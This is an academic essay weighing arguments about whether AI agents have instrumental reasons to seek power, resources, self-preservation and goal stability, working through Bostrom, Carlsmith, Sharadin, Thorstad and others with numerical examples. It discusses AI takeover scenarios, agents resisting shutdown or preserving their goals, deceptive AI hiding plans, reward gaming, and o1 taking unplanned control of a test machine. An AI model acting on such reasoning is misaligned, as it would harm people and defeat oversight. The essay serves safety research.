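Arbital generalises the argument. Suppose that for every plan an agent could follow, there is a better plan that uses one more joule of energy. Then no plan that leaves available energy unused is the best one. In one of Arbital's examples, an agent that wants to keep a button pressed uses up another star to raise the probability that it stays pressed from 0.999 to 0.9999. The agent gains only 0.0009 of the button's value, but the example assumes that the star has no better use.

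The gain is so small that a slight risk could outweigh it. In the paperclip example, the agent should not seek the equipment if the attempt has more than about a one in a thousand chance of destroying the paperclips. Carlsmith suggests that even a 1 per cent chance of this would make taking over the world "a less appealing strategy" for an agent that wanted a single paperclip. On the numbers above, a 1 per cent risk would reduce the agent's chance of success from 0.999 to about 0.99, a loss roughly nine times the possible gain.

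The risk matters only if failure would harm the goal. Suppose people would catch the agent nine times out of ten and switch it off, but leave its paperclips on the table. If caught, it would lose nothing it cares about, since the paperclips would be as likely to exist as before. It would still have a one in ten chance of gaining 0.000999, so it should try. The threat of being switched off therefore gives an agent less reason to behave once it has finished its task.

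A second goal can also keep an agent from checking its work. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and to spend the next week with their family. Taking over the world to check the paperclip would require a month of hacking and building infrastructure. If the week with their family is worth even a hundredth as much as the paperclip, they would lose ten times more by missing that week than they could gain by checking. But a sufficiently powerful agent might find a way to do both.

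Deadlines may also weaken an agent's reasons to seek power. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources first would delay the milk, so the agent has a reason not to do it. But after delivering the milk, it might still gather resources to check that it really was milk, and replace it if not. A strict deadline removes that reason to gather resources. Carlsmith's example is an agent that must fetch coffee within five minutes. If it can't take over the world in that time, doing so doesn't help, and nothing it does later can change whether the coffee arrived on time.

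Arbital accepts that an agent with a limited goal and a penalty for large effects on the world would probably use few resources. It regards such agents as exceptions that engineers would have to build deliberately, and expects a failed attempt to produce an agent that takes whatever it can use. But an engineer who cut the possible gain to a thousandth would need a much smaller penalty than one whose agent wanted as many paperclips as possible.

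Another idea is to build an agent that stops looking once it finds a good enough plan. Yudkowsky objects that such an agent might build a helper that does not stop, because that plan would be good enough too. If the agent accepts any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success, it could do the job itself with a 96 per cent chance or build a ruthless helper with a 99.99 per cent chance. Both plans meet its standard, so it has no reason to prefer the helper, and a slight aversion to building helpers would lead it to do the job itself. The danger is greater if the agent also wants to save effort, since building a helper might take the least effort.

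Yudkowsky also argues that companies will not be satisfied with easygoing agents. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that can solve hard problems, and training it to do so encourages persistence. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfiguration that let it control the programs on the test machine, and started a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text. The model took more control than the testers had planned for in order to finish the task, but the test doesn't show how strong its reason was, because OpenAI's account doesn't mention anything the model had to give up or any instruction against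 taking that control.

### When power becomes cheap

Most people don't spend their lives seeking power, which may seem to be evidence against the strong view. Carlsmith replies that this is largely because power is hard for them to get. Most people wouldn't find it worth the effort to try to start a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. If AI agents become so capable that gaining power is that easy, they might seek it even if they have little use for it.

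Bostrom makes this argument about a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could send out self-replicating probes and use the resources they gathered to protect its planet and to compute better ways of running it. Bostrom thinks this could continue indefinitely, even if each addition helped much less than the one before, because more resources would also keep getting easier to acquire.

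It could continue even if the agent cared less about the future than about the present. Suppose that the agent multiplies the value of everything by some fraction d for each year that it has to wait. If a probe costs c to launch and brings in resources worth v, the present value of launching one in t years is

d^t × (v − c)

This gets closer to zero as t increases, but it remains positive as long as v is greater than c. So the agent's reason to launch the probe gets weaker every year, but the agent would still prefer launching it to not doing so.

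Gallow objects that saying an agent would give up little to acquire resources assumes something about its desires. This objection has little force when the agent gives up only the energy spent on a probe, since nearly any agent could use that energy for its main goal. It has more force if the agent dislikes taking what belongs to others, because better technology doesn't reduce that dislike. Similarly, the billion-dollar cheque seems less tempting if it is made out to somebody else. Bostrom himself lists several reasons why even an unopposed superintelligence might not develop a technology, one of which is that a final value forbids it.

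Greater capability can reduce the benefits of power as well as the drawbacks of seeking it. In the server example, the servers were worth 0.49 to an agent that had a 50 per cent chance of success without them. A more capable agent that already has a 99.9 per cent chance can gain at most 0.001, so the drawbacks of taking the servers would have to shrink by a factor of 490 for the trade-off to stay the same. Similarly, a commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 essay argues that even if taking over the world becomes easier, an agent may gain less from it than from trade and compromise. If the agent's goal is open-ended, though, the benefits of more resources needn't shrink at all.

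Carlsmith's 2024 essay concludes that the classic arguments rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. An AI in that position doesn't need to worry about failing, so even a slight benefit can be enough reason to try. Without that assumption, we need to know how much the AI would gain, how likely it is to fail and what it would lose if it did. Carlsmith admits that his earlier report was "somewhat guilty" of paying too little attention to these trade-offs.

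The report's example of AI systems seeking resources has the same limitation. OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world containing blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, and gave neither team a direct reward for moving objects. Both teams still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. As Carlsmith notes, the researchers weren't trying to discourage this. The experiment shows that resources can be useful for opposite goals, but not that the players would have sought them despite a substantial downside.

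### Are effective plans dangerous in themselves?

The arguments so far depend on what an agent wants. Rob Bensinger argued in 2023 that we can expect danger without knowing this. Suppose we picked a plan at random from all possible plans, favouring shorter ones, and knew only that it would achieve something far beyond current human ability, such as running a fast simulation of a human brain. Bensinger thinks carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone. On this view, the danger comes from the difficulty of the task, because most plans powerful enough to achieve it would also be powerful enough to destroy us.

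Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, but Bensinger's claim is about most of the plans that would achieve one difficult goal. If Bensinger is right, we have some reason to worry about any process that searches for successful plans without checking whether they are safe.

But an AI agent doesn't pick its plans at random. Given the same task and the same available plans, an agent that dislikes lying will choose a different plan from one that hates people. Favouring short plans is also an assumption about how the agent chooses. A comparison that Carlsmith credits to Ben Garfinkel applies here too. Most ways of arranging car parts don't produce a working car, but we can infer little from this about whether a car from a factory will work, because engineers didn't arrange its parts at random.

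How much an agent has to give up to be safe depends on the available plans. Suppose the most effective plan for a task has a 90 per cent chance of success but would harm people, and the best harmless plan has an 85 per cent chance. If success is worth 1, an agent that cares only about the task has a reason of weight 0.05 to choose the harmful plan. An aversion to harming people worth more than 0.05 would change its choice. If the best harmless plan had only a 1 per cent chance of success, the aversion would have to be worth more than 0.89.

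If no harmless plan could succeed, an agent with a strong enough aversion would have to abandon the task. A company that still wanted the result would then have a reason to weaken the aversion or to use an agent without one. Bensinger's argument is therefore most worrying for tasks that nobody yet knows how to do safely. It is much less worrying for an agent that books flights, because there are plenty of harmless ways to do that.

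## The case that most goals give no such reason

The case for strong reasons assumes that more resources would help an agent with almost any goal, if only slightly. Sharadin (2024) denies this, arguing that once we define exactly what it means to promote a goal, many goals give an agent no reason, not even a weak one, to prefer extreme resources to moderate ones.

### The premise about resources

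Sharadin accepts the rule linking goals to reasons but disputes Bostrom's other premise, that acquiring extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have. Because the premise says "almost any", one odd exception wouldn't refute it, so Sharadin has to find a wide range of goals that such resources don't promote.

The premise sounds right, but Sharadin thinks we shouldn't rely on intuition when so much depends on the conclusion. If the conclusion is true, perhaps nobody should build such agents, or only governments should. The premise sounds right because more energy always seems to help. An agent can use electricity directly for many tasks, and as long as somebody will buy the surplus, it can sell what it doesn't need and buy something more useful.

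If promoting a goal means making its achievement more likely, we again need a baseline to compare that likelihood with. Bedke's choice of baseline affected how strong a reason sounds, and in Sharadin's argument the baseline also determines whether the agent has a reason at all.

### Why a fixed baseline fails

One proposal is to compare the goal's probability just after the action with its probability just before. Sharadin tests this on Artie, an academic who wants tenure and is choosing how often to publish.

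| Artie's plan | Chance that Artie adopts it | Chance of tenure if Artie does |
|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Publish sporadically | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Never publish | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Before Artie chooses, the chance of tenure is

0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911

If Artie then decides to publish sporadically, the chance falls from 0.911 to 0.75, so on this proposal, publishing sporadically counts against getting tenure. That is absurd, because publishing sporadically may not be Artie's best plan, but it is far better than publishing nothing.

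The baseline is so high only because Artie is conscientious. Suppose he were lazy, with a 0.8 chance of never publishing and a 0.1 chance of each of the other plans. His chance of tenure beforehand would be about 0.17, so publishing sporadically would promote tenure, even though it would lead to tenure exactly as often as before.

Other fixed baselines have similar problems. One baseline is doing nothing. Suppose Artie has applied for a job and will get it only if he leaves the hiring committee alone. Doing nothing is then the only way to promote getting the job, but it can't make him more likely to get the job than doing nothing does. Another baseline is whatever the agent would otherwise do. Suppose emailing either the department chair or the dean would guarantee Artie the job, and he will email the dean if he doesn't email the chair. By this baseline, emailing the chair doesn't promote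 getting the job, even though it guarantees that he gets it.

### Extreme resources rather than what?

Sharadin and Dellsén, in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, propose to give up on a single baseline. Actions promote goals only in comparison with other actions. In terms of probability, doing A rather than B promotes a goal if and only if

P(goal if A) > P(goal if B)

Publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. These are the answers we wanted. When people say that something promotes a goal without naming an alternative, the context usually makes clear what they are comparing it with.

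If promotion works like this, so do instrumental reasons, and some alarming claims become harmless. For example, almost whatever Brett wants, he has a reason to eat people rather than poison, since he could achieve very little if he were dead. If we say only that he has a reason to eat people, he sounds dangerous. But this reason is no cause for concern unless he is likely to have nothing else to eat.

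Bostrom's premise needs a comparison too. If we compare acquiring extreme resources with acquiring none, the premise is very plausible, because an agent with nothing can hardly do anything. But the resulting reason is dangerous only if the agent has to choose between extreme resources and none, and Sharadin thinks such choices would be rare. We could make them rarer still by giving every agent, human or artificial, a basic income.

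Alternatively, we could compare extreme resources with moderate ones. A reason to prefer extreme resources would often be dangerous, assuming that people are safe only if the agent stops at a moderate level. But Sharadin thinks the premise is false on this comparison. If I want to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now, a dollar will do as well as a million. If I want to belong to the middle class, extreme wealth would prevent it. Bostrom's argument requires a comparison on which almost any goal favours extreme resources and that preference is dangerous, and Sharadin argues that we have no reason to expect one.

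A defender of Bostrom might reply that most of a superintelligent agent's goals would require extreme resources. Sharadin answers that nobody has given a reason to think so. Besides, Bostrom's argument was meant to work without any knowledge of the agent's goals. This is a good answer to Bostrom, but it is less reassuring about the agents people will build. We know something about what developers want, and they are more likely to build an agent that makes as much money as possible than one that buys gum.

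### Making the world fit the goal

Some philosophers think an action can promote a goal without making the goal more likely to be achieved. For example, an agent whose goal is to achieve nothing can't succeed, because success would be an achievement, so no action can make success more likely. Yet ruining one of its other projects would seem to bring the agent closer to what it wants.

On the fit account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the world the goal describes. If Sia wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world where she has counted 99 per cent of them fits her goal better than one where she has counted half. Counting each grain therefore promotes her goal.

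On this account, acquiring resources usually does not by itself promote a goal. If an agent's goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach, becoming rich does not increase the number of grains counted. Similarly, if a person with a million dollars acquires one more, the world is no closer to one in which that person has bought gum. Sharadin concludes that acquiring extreme resources promotes a goal, in this sense, only if the goal itself involves having them.

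The fit account in this simple form seems to rule out too much. If I want to be in Paris, buying a ticket doesn't bring me any closer to it, so on a strict reading I have no instrumental reason to buy one. The account would remove the reason for almost any preparation, even if sensible and harmless, so we would expect it to remove the reason to gather resources too.

Defenders of the fit account recognize this problem and usually add that raising the probability of a goal can also promote it. Sharadin replies that this would again require a baseline, so we would be back to comparing extreme resources with some particular alternative. Sharadin's case therefore depends mainly on the claim that moderate resources are often as good as extreme ones.

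### Goals that always leave more to do

Sharadin's gum buyer seems to have little in common with Bostrom's main example, an agent that calculates the decimals of pi. Sharadin admits that if extreme resources promote open-ended goals, an agent with such a goal would be frightening. But Bostrom's conclusion is about superintelligent agents in general. To support it, he would have to show that most such agents would have open-ended goals, or at least that most possible goals are open-ended.

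Sharadin also doubts that pursuing extreme resources would promote even open-ended goals. Like Gallow, Sharadin distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. Pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail in more devastating ways.

This second argument works for some open-ended goals and not for others. Suppose an agent that gathers moderate resources is certain to calculate 10^15 digits of pi. If it tries for extreme resources, it has a 1 per cent chance of calculating 10^20 digits and a 99 per cent chance of losing everything and calculating none. An agent that mainly wants to be sure of a trillion digits should settle for moderate resources, because they guarantee that many and the gamble has only a 1 per cent chance of doing so. But an agent that values every digit equally should gamble, because the gamble yields 10^18 digits on average, a thousand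 times as many as moderate resources would.

Sharadin asks which course makes the agent more likely to satisfy its goal. That question doesn't help with the second agent, which can always calculate more digits. Sharadin and Dellsén's full account handles such goals better because it uses expected fit, which is how well the world would fit the goal on average across the possible outcomes. If ten times as many digits fit the goal ten times as well, the gamble promotes the goal after all. Sharadin's other argument is more effective because it doesn't depend on how the agent feels about gambling.

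### What if the improvement is tiny?

Sharadin's contrastive test sets no minimum difference in probability. If doing A makes a goal even one part in a billion more likely than doing B does, then doing A rather than B promotes the goal, and the agent has a reason to do A rather than B. So the reason to seek extreme rather than moderate resources disappears only if moderate resources serve the goal exactly as well.

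Even buying gum may not meet this standard. I could drop my dollar down a drain, or find that the price has gone up to $1.05. If the store had run out of gum, I could use a million dollars to send people to every other shop in town. Perhaps a dollar gives me a 98 per cent chance of getting gum and a million dollars gives me a 98.01 per cent chance. Having the million is slightly better for my goal, for the same reason that Bostrom's paperclip maker can gain by recounting its paperclips.

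*Instrumental Rationality*'s example of the pointless second drug suggests that we can test a supposed reason by asking whether it would decide the choice if there were no drawbacks. If I cared only about gum and someone offered me the million dollars at no trouble, I should accept, so I seem to have a reason to accept, though a very weak one.

Sharadin could answer that the argument is about acting to acquire resources, and earning a million dollars takes time. If I want the gum right now, setting out to become a millionaire will probably prevent me from getting it.

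The gum buyer has a reason to prefer moderate resources if it has a deadline, and a very weak reason to prefer extreme resources if it has no deadline and an easy way to get rich. Its chances of getting the gum with moderate and with extreme resources will rarely be exactly equal. An agent that can't estimate probabilities to twelve decimal places might treat them as equal, but it would be ignoring the difference because it is small.

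What counts as moderate also depends on the goal. A dollar is plenty for an agent that wants gum, but one that wants to cure a cancer might do noticeably better with every extra laboratory. For many goals between these two, extra resources help a little and then hardly at all. Sharadin's argument gives us good reason to think that the benefit is often negligible, but it doesn't show that the benefit is zero.

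Sharadin's rule makes the reason even harder to avoid, because it gives an agent a reason to do anything that promotes at least one of its goals. Suppose that one possible goal in a hundred favours extreme resources over moderate ones. An agent with a hundred goals, each picked independently at random, would have a 63 per cent chance of having at least one such goal (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). So most agents could have a reason to seek extreme resources even if most goals do not give one.

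That reason might not affect what the agent does. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes this point about self-preservation, which can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals taken together. For example, staying switched on might help an agent finish a proof but prevent it from obeying an instruction to shut down. To predict what it will do, we need to know how much it cares about each goal. Once we grant that even very slight improvements give an agent reasons, Sharadin and Bostrom disagree mostly about how strong those reasons are, and Sharadin suspects that any dangerous ones are very weak.

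### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Another argument concerns goal preservation. Bostrom holds that an agent usually has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes a stricter version, in which an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function will never knowingly alter it.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to your ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing your ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis relies on means-rationality, which an agent violates when it has a goal but fails to take a means that the goal requires. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has to take the means to it. There is therefore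 no time at which abandoning the goal makes the agent irrational.

A common account of instrumental rationality, the wide-scope approach, lends this some support. *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason* (Way 2010) explains that this approach requires you either to intend the necessary means to your end or not to intend the end. If I intend to catch an early train and need to set an alarm, I can comply by setting the alarm or by giving up on the train. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes the objection that I could also comply by ceasing to believe that I need an alarm, which seems less rational than the other two responses.

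The most direct reply to the timing problem comes from a discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on the online forum LessWrong. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she first presses a button that locks in her goal, she will lose that goal overnight and leave the wall unfinished. According to Southan and colleagues' argument, she can leave the button alone without ever being irrational, because she paints while she has the goal and stops once she has lost it.

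The critic answers that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants a blue wall, and she knows she won't get one unless she keeps wanting it. Means-irrationality is the failure to take a necessary means, so it doesn't matter that she will have lost interest by the time the wall is left unfinished.

Southan and colleagues anticipate this and call it the "delay objection". They agree that it would normally be irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to achieve a goal it has.

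This exception is hard to accept in Marian's case. She now wants the wall to be blue, and it won't be if she gives away her paint tonight or gives up her goal, so both choices are equally bad for what she wants. The exception makes more sense for goals that depend on our still having them. For example, someone may want to see a film tomorrow only if they still feel like it then, so they would have nothing to regret if they lost interest.

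Part of the dispute is about how an agent evaluates its future. Suppose an agent tries to maximise the total value it expects over all future times. If it judges that value by its current goals, it will normally protect those goals. It could instead judge each future time by the goals it will have then. A commenter points out that such an agent wouldn't be indifferent to changes in its goals either, because it would want to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve.

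Rhys Southan replies in the same discussion that the argument assumes neither kind of agent. The claim is only that abandoning a goal doesn't dissatisfy anything, not that it satisfies something. Another commenter, Seth Herd, objects that this makes a goal too unlike a desire. In Herd's example, someone who tells their boss that finishing a report is their goal, but has no desire to finish it, is more or less lying. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and warns against assuming that a superintelligence would care about things the way people do.

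Other critics think the argument fits only very short-sighted agents. Suppose two actions each produce ten paperclips now, but one also makes the agent want cakes instead. An agent that counts only the next batch has no reason to prefer either action. If the action that changed its goal produced eleven paperclips, the agent would take it. An agent that counts all the paperclips it will ever make would refuse, unless it valued one extra paperclip now more than all the later ones. Southan considers short-sightedness irrelevant, because the argument is about what rationality requires of any agent, not what a particular agent will do.

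This argument weakens the convergence thesis less than it first seems to. Southan accepts that preserving a goal is usually rational and normally makes the goal more likely to be achieved. By the linking rule, an agent then has an instrumental reason to preserve its goal, even if rationality doesn't require it to act on that reason. Southan also finds it plausible that AI systems will protect their goals for other reasons, such as already preferring to keep them.

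The strength of this reason depends on what would happen if the goal changed. Suppose Marian has a 90 per cent chance of finishing the wall if she presses the button and no chance if she doesn't. If a blue wall is worth 1, her reason to press the button has a weight of 0.9. If a neighbour would otherwise have an 80 per cent chance of finishing the wall, the weight falls to 0.1. If her new goal would lead her to paint the wall blue just as reliably, she has no reason of this kind to press the button.

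## The case that the reasons exist but fall short of catastrophe

An AI agent could have a use for power over people and still not want it enough to take it. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments for catastrophe do not rule this out. Sharadin's gum buyer has no use for a million dollars because one dollar is enough to buy gum. Thorstad's agents, by contrast, would find the extra resources useful, but they also care about what they would have to do to get them.

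### Three claims of rising strength

Like Gallow, Thorstad separates two claims in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence. Goal Realization is the claim that several things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. An argument for catastrophe also needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

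The step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit needs an argument because agents usually have more than one goal. Thorstad, for example, wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law as well as money. He admits that he sometimes compromises these values, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a large gain.

Gallow had a different reason for not trying to become a billionaire, which was the time it would take. A more capable agent might need much less time, so that obstacle could shrink as AI improves, whereas greater capability wouldn't make Thorstad any more willing to rob a bank.

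Whether Catastrophic Goal Pursuit follows depends on how far an agent would go to get resources or power. Thorstad hopes to receive a salary every month, so he pursues money. Far fewer people pursue it in ways that greatly harm others, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Most people couldn't get such control, but Thorstad thinks most also find the idea unappealing. Similarly, an AI agent that rents ten extra servers pursues resources without threatening anybody.

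Several recent definitions of instrumental convergence include only Goal Realization. As Thorstad points out, Adam Bales and colleagues define it as the claim that acquiring resources, improving oneself and resisting shutdown are useful for a wide variety of final goals. We can't infer what agents will do from that alone. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith adds that an attempt at takeover is rational only if the AI can plan in pursuit of goals, has goals of the right kind, and has incentives that favour trying. Thorstad's objection therefore weakens Bostrom's original inference more than Carlsmith's later account, which already treats the agent's incentives as a separate question.

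### The argument from misalignment

Carlsmith argues in an earlier report that developers will have strong incentives to build powerful agents, and that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. On his account, some of the misaligned agents will then seek power over people on a scale that ends in catastrophe. Thorstad extracts a simpler argument from this and similar accounts. The first premise is that people will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents. The second is that misaligned agents would probably pursue certain things far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is supposed to follow from these two premises.

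Whether the premises are true depends on what "misaligned" means. Definitions vary, but a misaligned agent is roughly one with goals that people did not intend or would not want. An agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would qualify. Under this broad definition, the first premise is very likely true, but there is little reason to believe the second. A stricter definition makes the second premise more plausible but the first much harder to establish.

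Thorstad suggests two kinds of misalignment that might be severe enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent treats some kinds of human disempowerment as far less bad than we would want it to. In "rapid swamping", an agent values some goal so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the disvalue of disempowering people.

Suppose an agent looks for cures for diseases and values each cure at 1. It could find 40 by working with people and 200 by taking control of every hospital and laboratory, so taking control would gain it 160. It will work with people if it counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 10,000, but it will take control if it counts the loss as only 100. Suppose another agent counts the loss as 10,000 but also values every chemical compound it tests at 1. If taking control would let it test a million more compounds, it will take control.

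Underweighting a harm is catastrophic only if the agent assigns it less disvalue than the value of what the agent could gain. An agent that counted the loss as 1,000 would be wrong by a factor of ten but would still leave the hospitals alone. Swamping also depends on how much the agent can achieve, which makes it harder to detect. If the agent that values compounds could test only a thousand more, it would work with people and its values would look safe, but the same values would become dangerous once it could test a million.

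*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) suggests some simple safeguards against bad trade-offs. One is to have the agent estimate the probability that people would judge an act not to be morally catastrophic, then multiply the act's value by that probability or its square. This wouldn't be enough for some open-ended goals. In an example from Arbital, a superintelligence could make 10^55 paperclips by seizing everything or 10^30 by trading. Suppose it estimates a one-in-a-million chance that people would judge the seizure not to be morally catastrophic. Squaring that probability gives 10^−12, so the seizure still scores 10^43, far more than the 10^30 that trading could score at most.

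Thorstad also suggests having the agent ignore any act whose probability of being acceptable falls below some threshold. That would rule out the seizure however many paperclips it produced. Capping the total value the agent can place on paperclips could also work. But these safeguards help only if designers can get the agent to adopt them, and all but the cap also require the agent to judge accurately what people would find catastrophic.

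### How severe misalignment might arise

Developers often can't specify exactly what they want, so they reward something easier to measure. Thorstad cites an agent rewarded for minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, which learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a much worse case, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives every living person tumours within weeks, because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

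An agent may also learn a goal that works well in training and badly elsewhere. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, and it also developed the goal of collecting keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, then caused deforestation in new environments.

Thorstad accepts that errors like these will happen and that some may go unnoticed. But the key collector was a simple agent trained to play a game, and he thinks no known error of this kind is nearly severe enough to cause a catastrophe. He also expects the range of such errors to narrow as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments, much as it does in humans.

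However varied the training is, it can't include a real opportunity to take over the world. Developers could stage one, but a sufficiently capable agent might be able to tell that it was staged. Its first real opportunity would therefore be new in at least one important respect, and good behaviour in training would be weaker evidence of how the agent would act then than of how it would act ordinarily.

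### Knowing what is wrong and caring about it

Russell's cancer machine seems to have missed the point of its instructions. Examples like this assume that an agent is clever enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand or respond to the reasons against doing so, which Thorstad calls the "wise fool problem". Language models already seem to understand many of those reasons.

Thorstad tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering, not to cause unnecessary harm.

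This is good evidence against one route to disaster. If people can give an agent its goals in ordinary language, and it interprets them as a sensible colleague would, a careless instruction is much less dangerous than if the agent took it literally. Thorstad is right that we shouldn't assume superintelligent agents will need their goals in a cruder form.

But the model's answer doesn't show what it would do. A con artist may understand exactly why fraud is wrong and use that understanding to sound trustworthy. Thorstad (2024) distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and says that anyone who expects superintelligent agents to lack the motivation must argue for it. That is fair, but anyone who relies on agents having the motivation needs an argument too. How agents behave when their goals conflict with what they know to be right is better evidence of motivation than how they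 answer moral questions.

Thorstad also notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would hardly serve its goals by telling us its plans. A decent agent and a deceptive one would therefore give the same reassuring answer about the tumours, so the answer should barely change our opinion of which one we are talking to. GPT-4o's answer is still some evidence about GPT-4o, because it is hard to believe that it was hiding such a plan. The same answer would be weaker evidence about a far more capable agent, the kind that could disempower us.

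Training raises a similar difficulty. Thorstad distinguishes what developers reward an agent for from what the agent learns to aim at. He argues from this that an agent trained with a simple reward may still develop sophisticated ways of thinking, so we shouldn't model it as a simple machine. But the same distinction also implies that an agent rewarded for considerate answers may have learned to give them without caring about people.

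None of this shows that future agents will lack moral motivation, and they wouldn't need much of it to leave humanity in control. Thorstad remarks that his own moral motivation is imperfect, yet he is not trying to take over the world. Tarsney, however, describes both Thorstad's and Gallow's arguments as "primarily negative". Both find a lack of support for the claim that agents will seek power, but neither offers a comprehensive case against it.

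### How weak are the dangerous reasons?

Sharadin makes the more positive claim that any dangerous convergent reasons are probably very weak, and "potentially maximally weak". Sharadin attributes the argument to a companion paper, *How Strong Are The Instrumental Reasons to Destroy Humanity?* (2024). The paper's text does not seem to be public.

A maximally weak reason might be one that any opposing reason would outweigh. The gum buyer's reason to prefer a million dollars comes close, because the money raises the chance of getting the gum only from 98 to 98.01 per cent. That adds 0.0001 of the gum's value, which a tiny inconvenience could outweigh. But the reason can't be this weak for every goal, since an agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible could gain enormously from extreme resources.

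Perhaps the claim is about what we can infer without knowing an agent's goal. If one goal would give an agent a strong reason to seek extreme resources and another would give it a minute one, we can count on only the minute one. A convergent reason could be extremely weak in this sense even if many agents had strong reasons. That would be a good objection to an argument that assumes nothing about what agents want, but we couldn't learn from it how strong any actual agent's reasons are.

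Sharadin also thinks that agents in dangerous situations would plausibly have strong reasons to acquire moderate resources, and leaves open what the balance of reasons would favour. But if reasons are contrastive, as Sharadin holds, a strong reason to acquire moderate resources needn't count against acquiring extreme ones. Suppose the gum buyer has no chance of getting gum without money. Its reason to get a dollar rather than nothing has a weight of 0.98, and its reason to get a million dollars rather than nothing has a weight of 0.9801. Since both reasons only favour having money over having none, neither is a reason to stop at a dollar.

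An agent with moderate resources is safer because it has little to gain from more. Once it has a dollar, a small risk of losing it or a slight dislike of taking what belongs to others would be enough to stop it from taking more. Without either, its strong reason to get the first dollar won't stop it from getting the rest.

### When a weak reason is enough

The best reply to both Thorstad and Sharadin is that even a weak reason decides a choice if nothing opposes it. In Yudkowsky's example, a superintelligence blocks Earth's sunlight to gain less than a billionth of the Sun's energy.

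In the formal paper by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, as Thorstad describes it, an agent moves resources between regions of the universe. If the agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, it will strip that region whenever it can gain by using the resources elsewhere. If it values what happens there by at most c, it will still draw on those resources when it can gain more than c elsewhere.

Thorstad finds the result about indifference plausible but not especially novel, since people already destroy things whose welfare they care little about, such as coffee beans. He objects that the model gives us no reason to expect agents to care so little about people. In the model, an agent's concern for the region where people live is a number that its designers could make large.

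Designers of a real system may have no such number to adjust, because its values emerge from training. Even if they did, setting it high might not leave people in control. An agent that cared a great deal about the region where people live would have a strong reason to rearrange it to suit its own values. To be safe in this respect, it would have to care about people's control over their own lives, not just their welfare.

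There is also a question about how many agents have to be dangerous. Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of agents, but Carlsmith's premise is only that some misaligned systems will seek power over people. Suppose that each new agent has one chance in 10,000 of lacking any concern for people, independently of the others. Among 30,000 agents, the chance that at least one lacks it is

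1 − 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.95

To bring this below 1 per cent, developers would have to reduce each agent's chance to about one in three million.

This would require far more confidence than developers are likely to have. Tarsney argues that if agents tend to seek power by default, and if aligning them is hard, we shouldn't be extremely confident before deploying an agent that training has removed the tendency. A developer who was 99.9 per cent sure about each agent should still expect about 30 out of 30,000 independent agents to have kept the tendency. Tarsney is not sure, however, that alignment will be hard.

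The assumption of independence matters a great deal here, because thousands of agents may be copies of one model and share its values. If there were only ten models, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being indifferent to people, the chance that at least one was indifferent would be about 0.1 per cent. But an indifferent model would then have thousands of copies, which might help one another.

To cause a catastrophe, an agent that is indifferent to people also has to be able to overpower them. Most people share Thorstad's reluctance to rob a bank, but banks have vaults because some don't. A vault can protect the money from a few robbers without anyone having to make every customer honest. It would be much less useful against a robber stronger than the bank, the police and everyone else who might intervene.

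## The case that strength depends on the agent's power and alternatives

A vault stops some bank robbers from succeeding and deters others from trying. Someone who expects to end up in prison has a weaker reason to rob a bank than someone who expects to get away with it. Someone with a good job has a weaker reason than someone with no income, because the employed person would lose more by going to prison.

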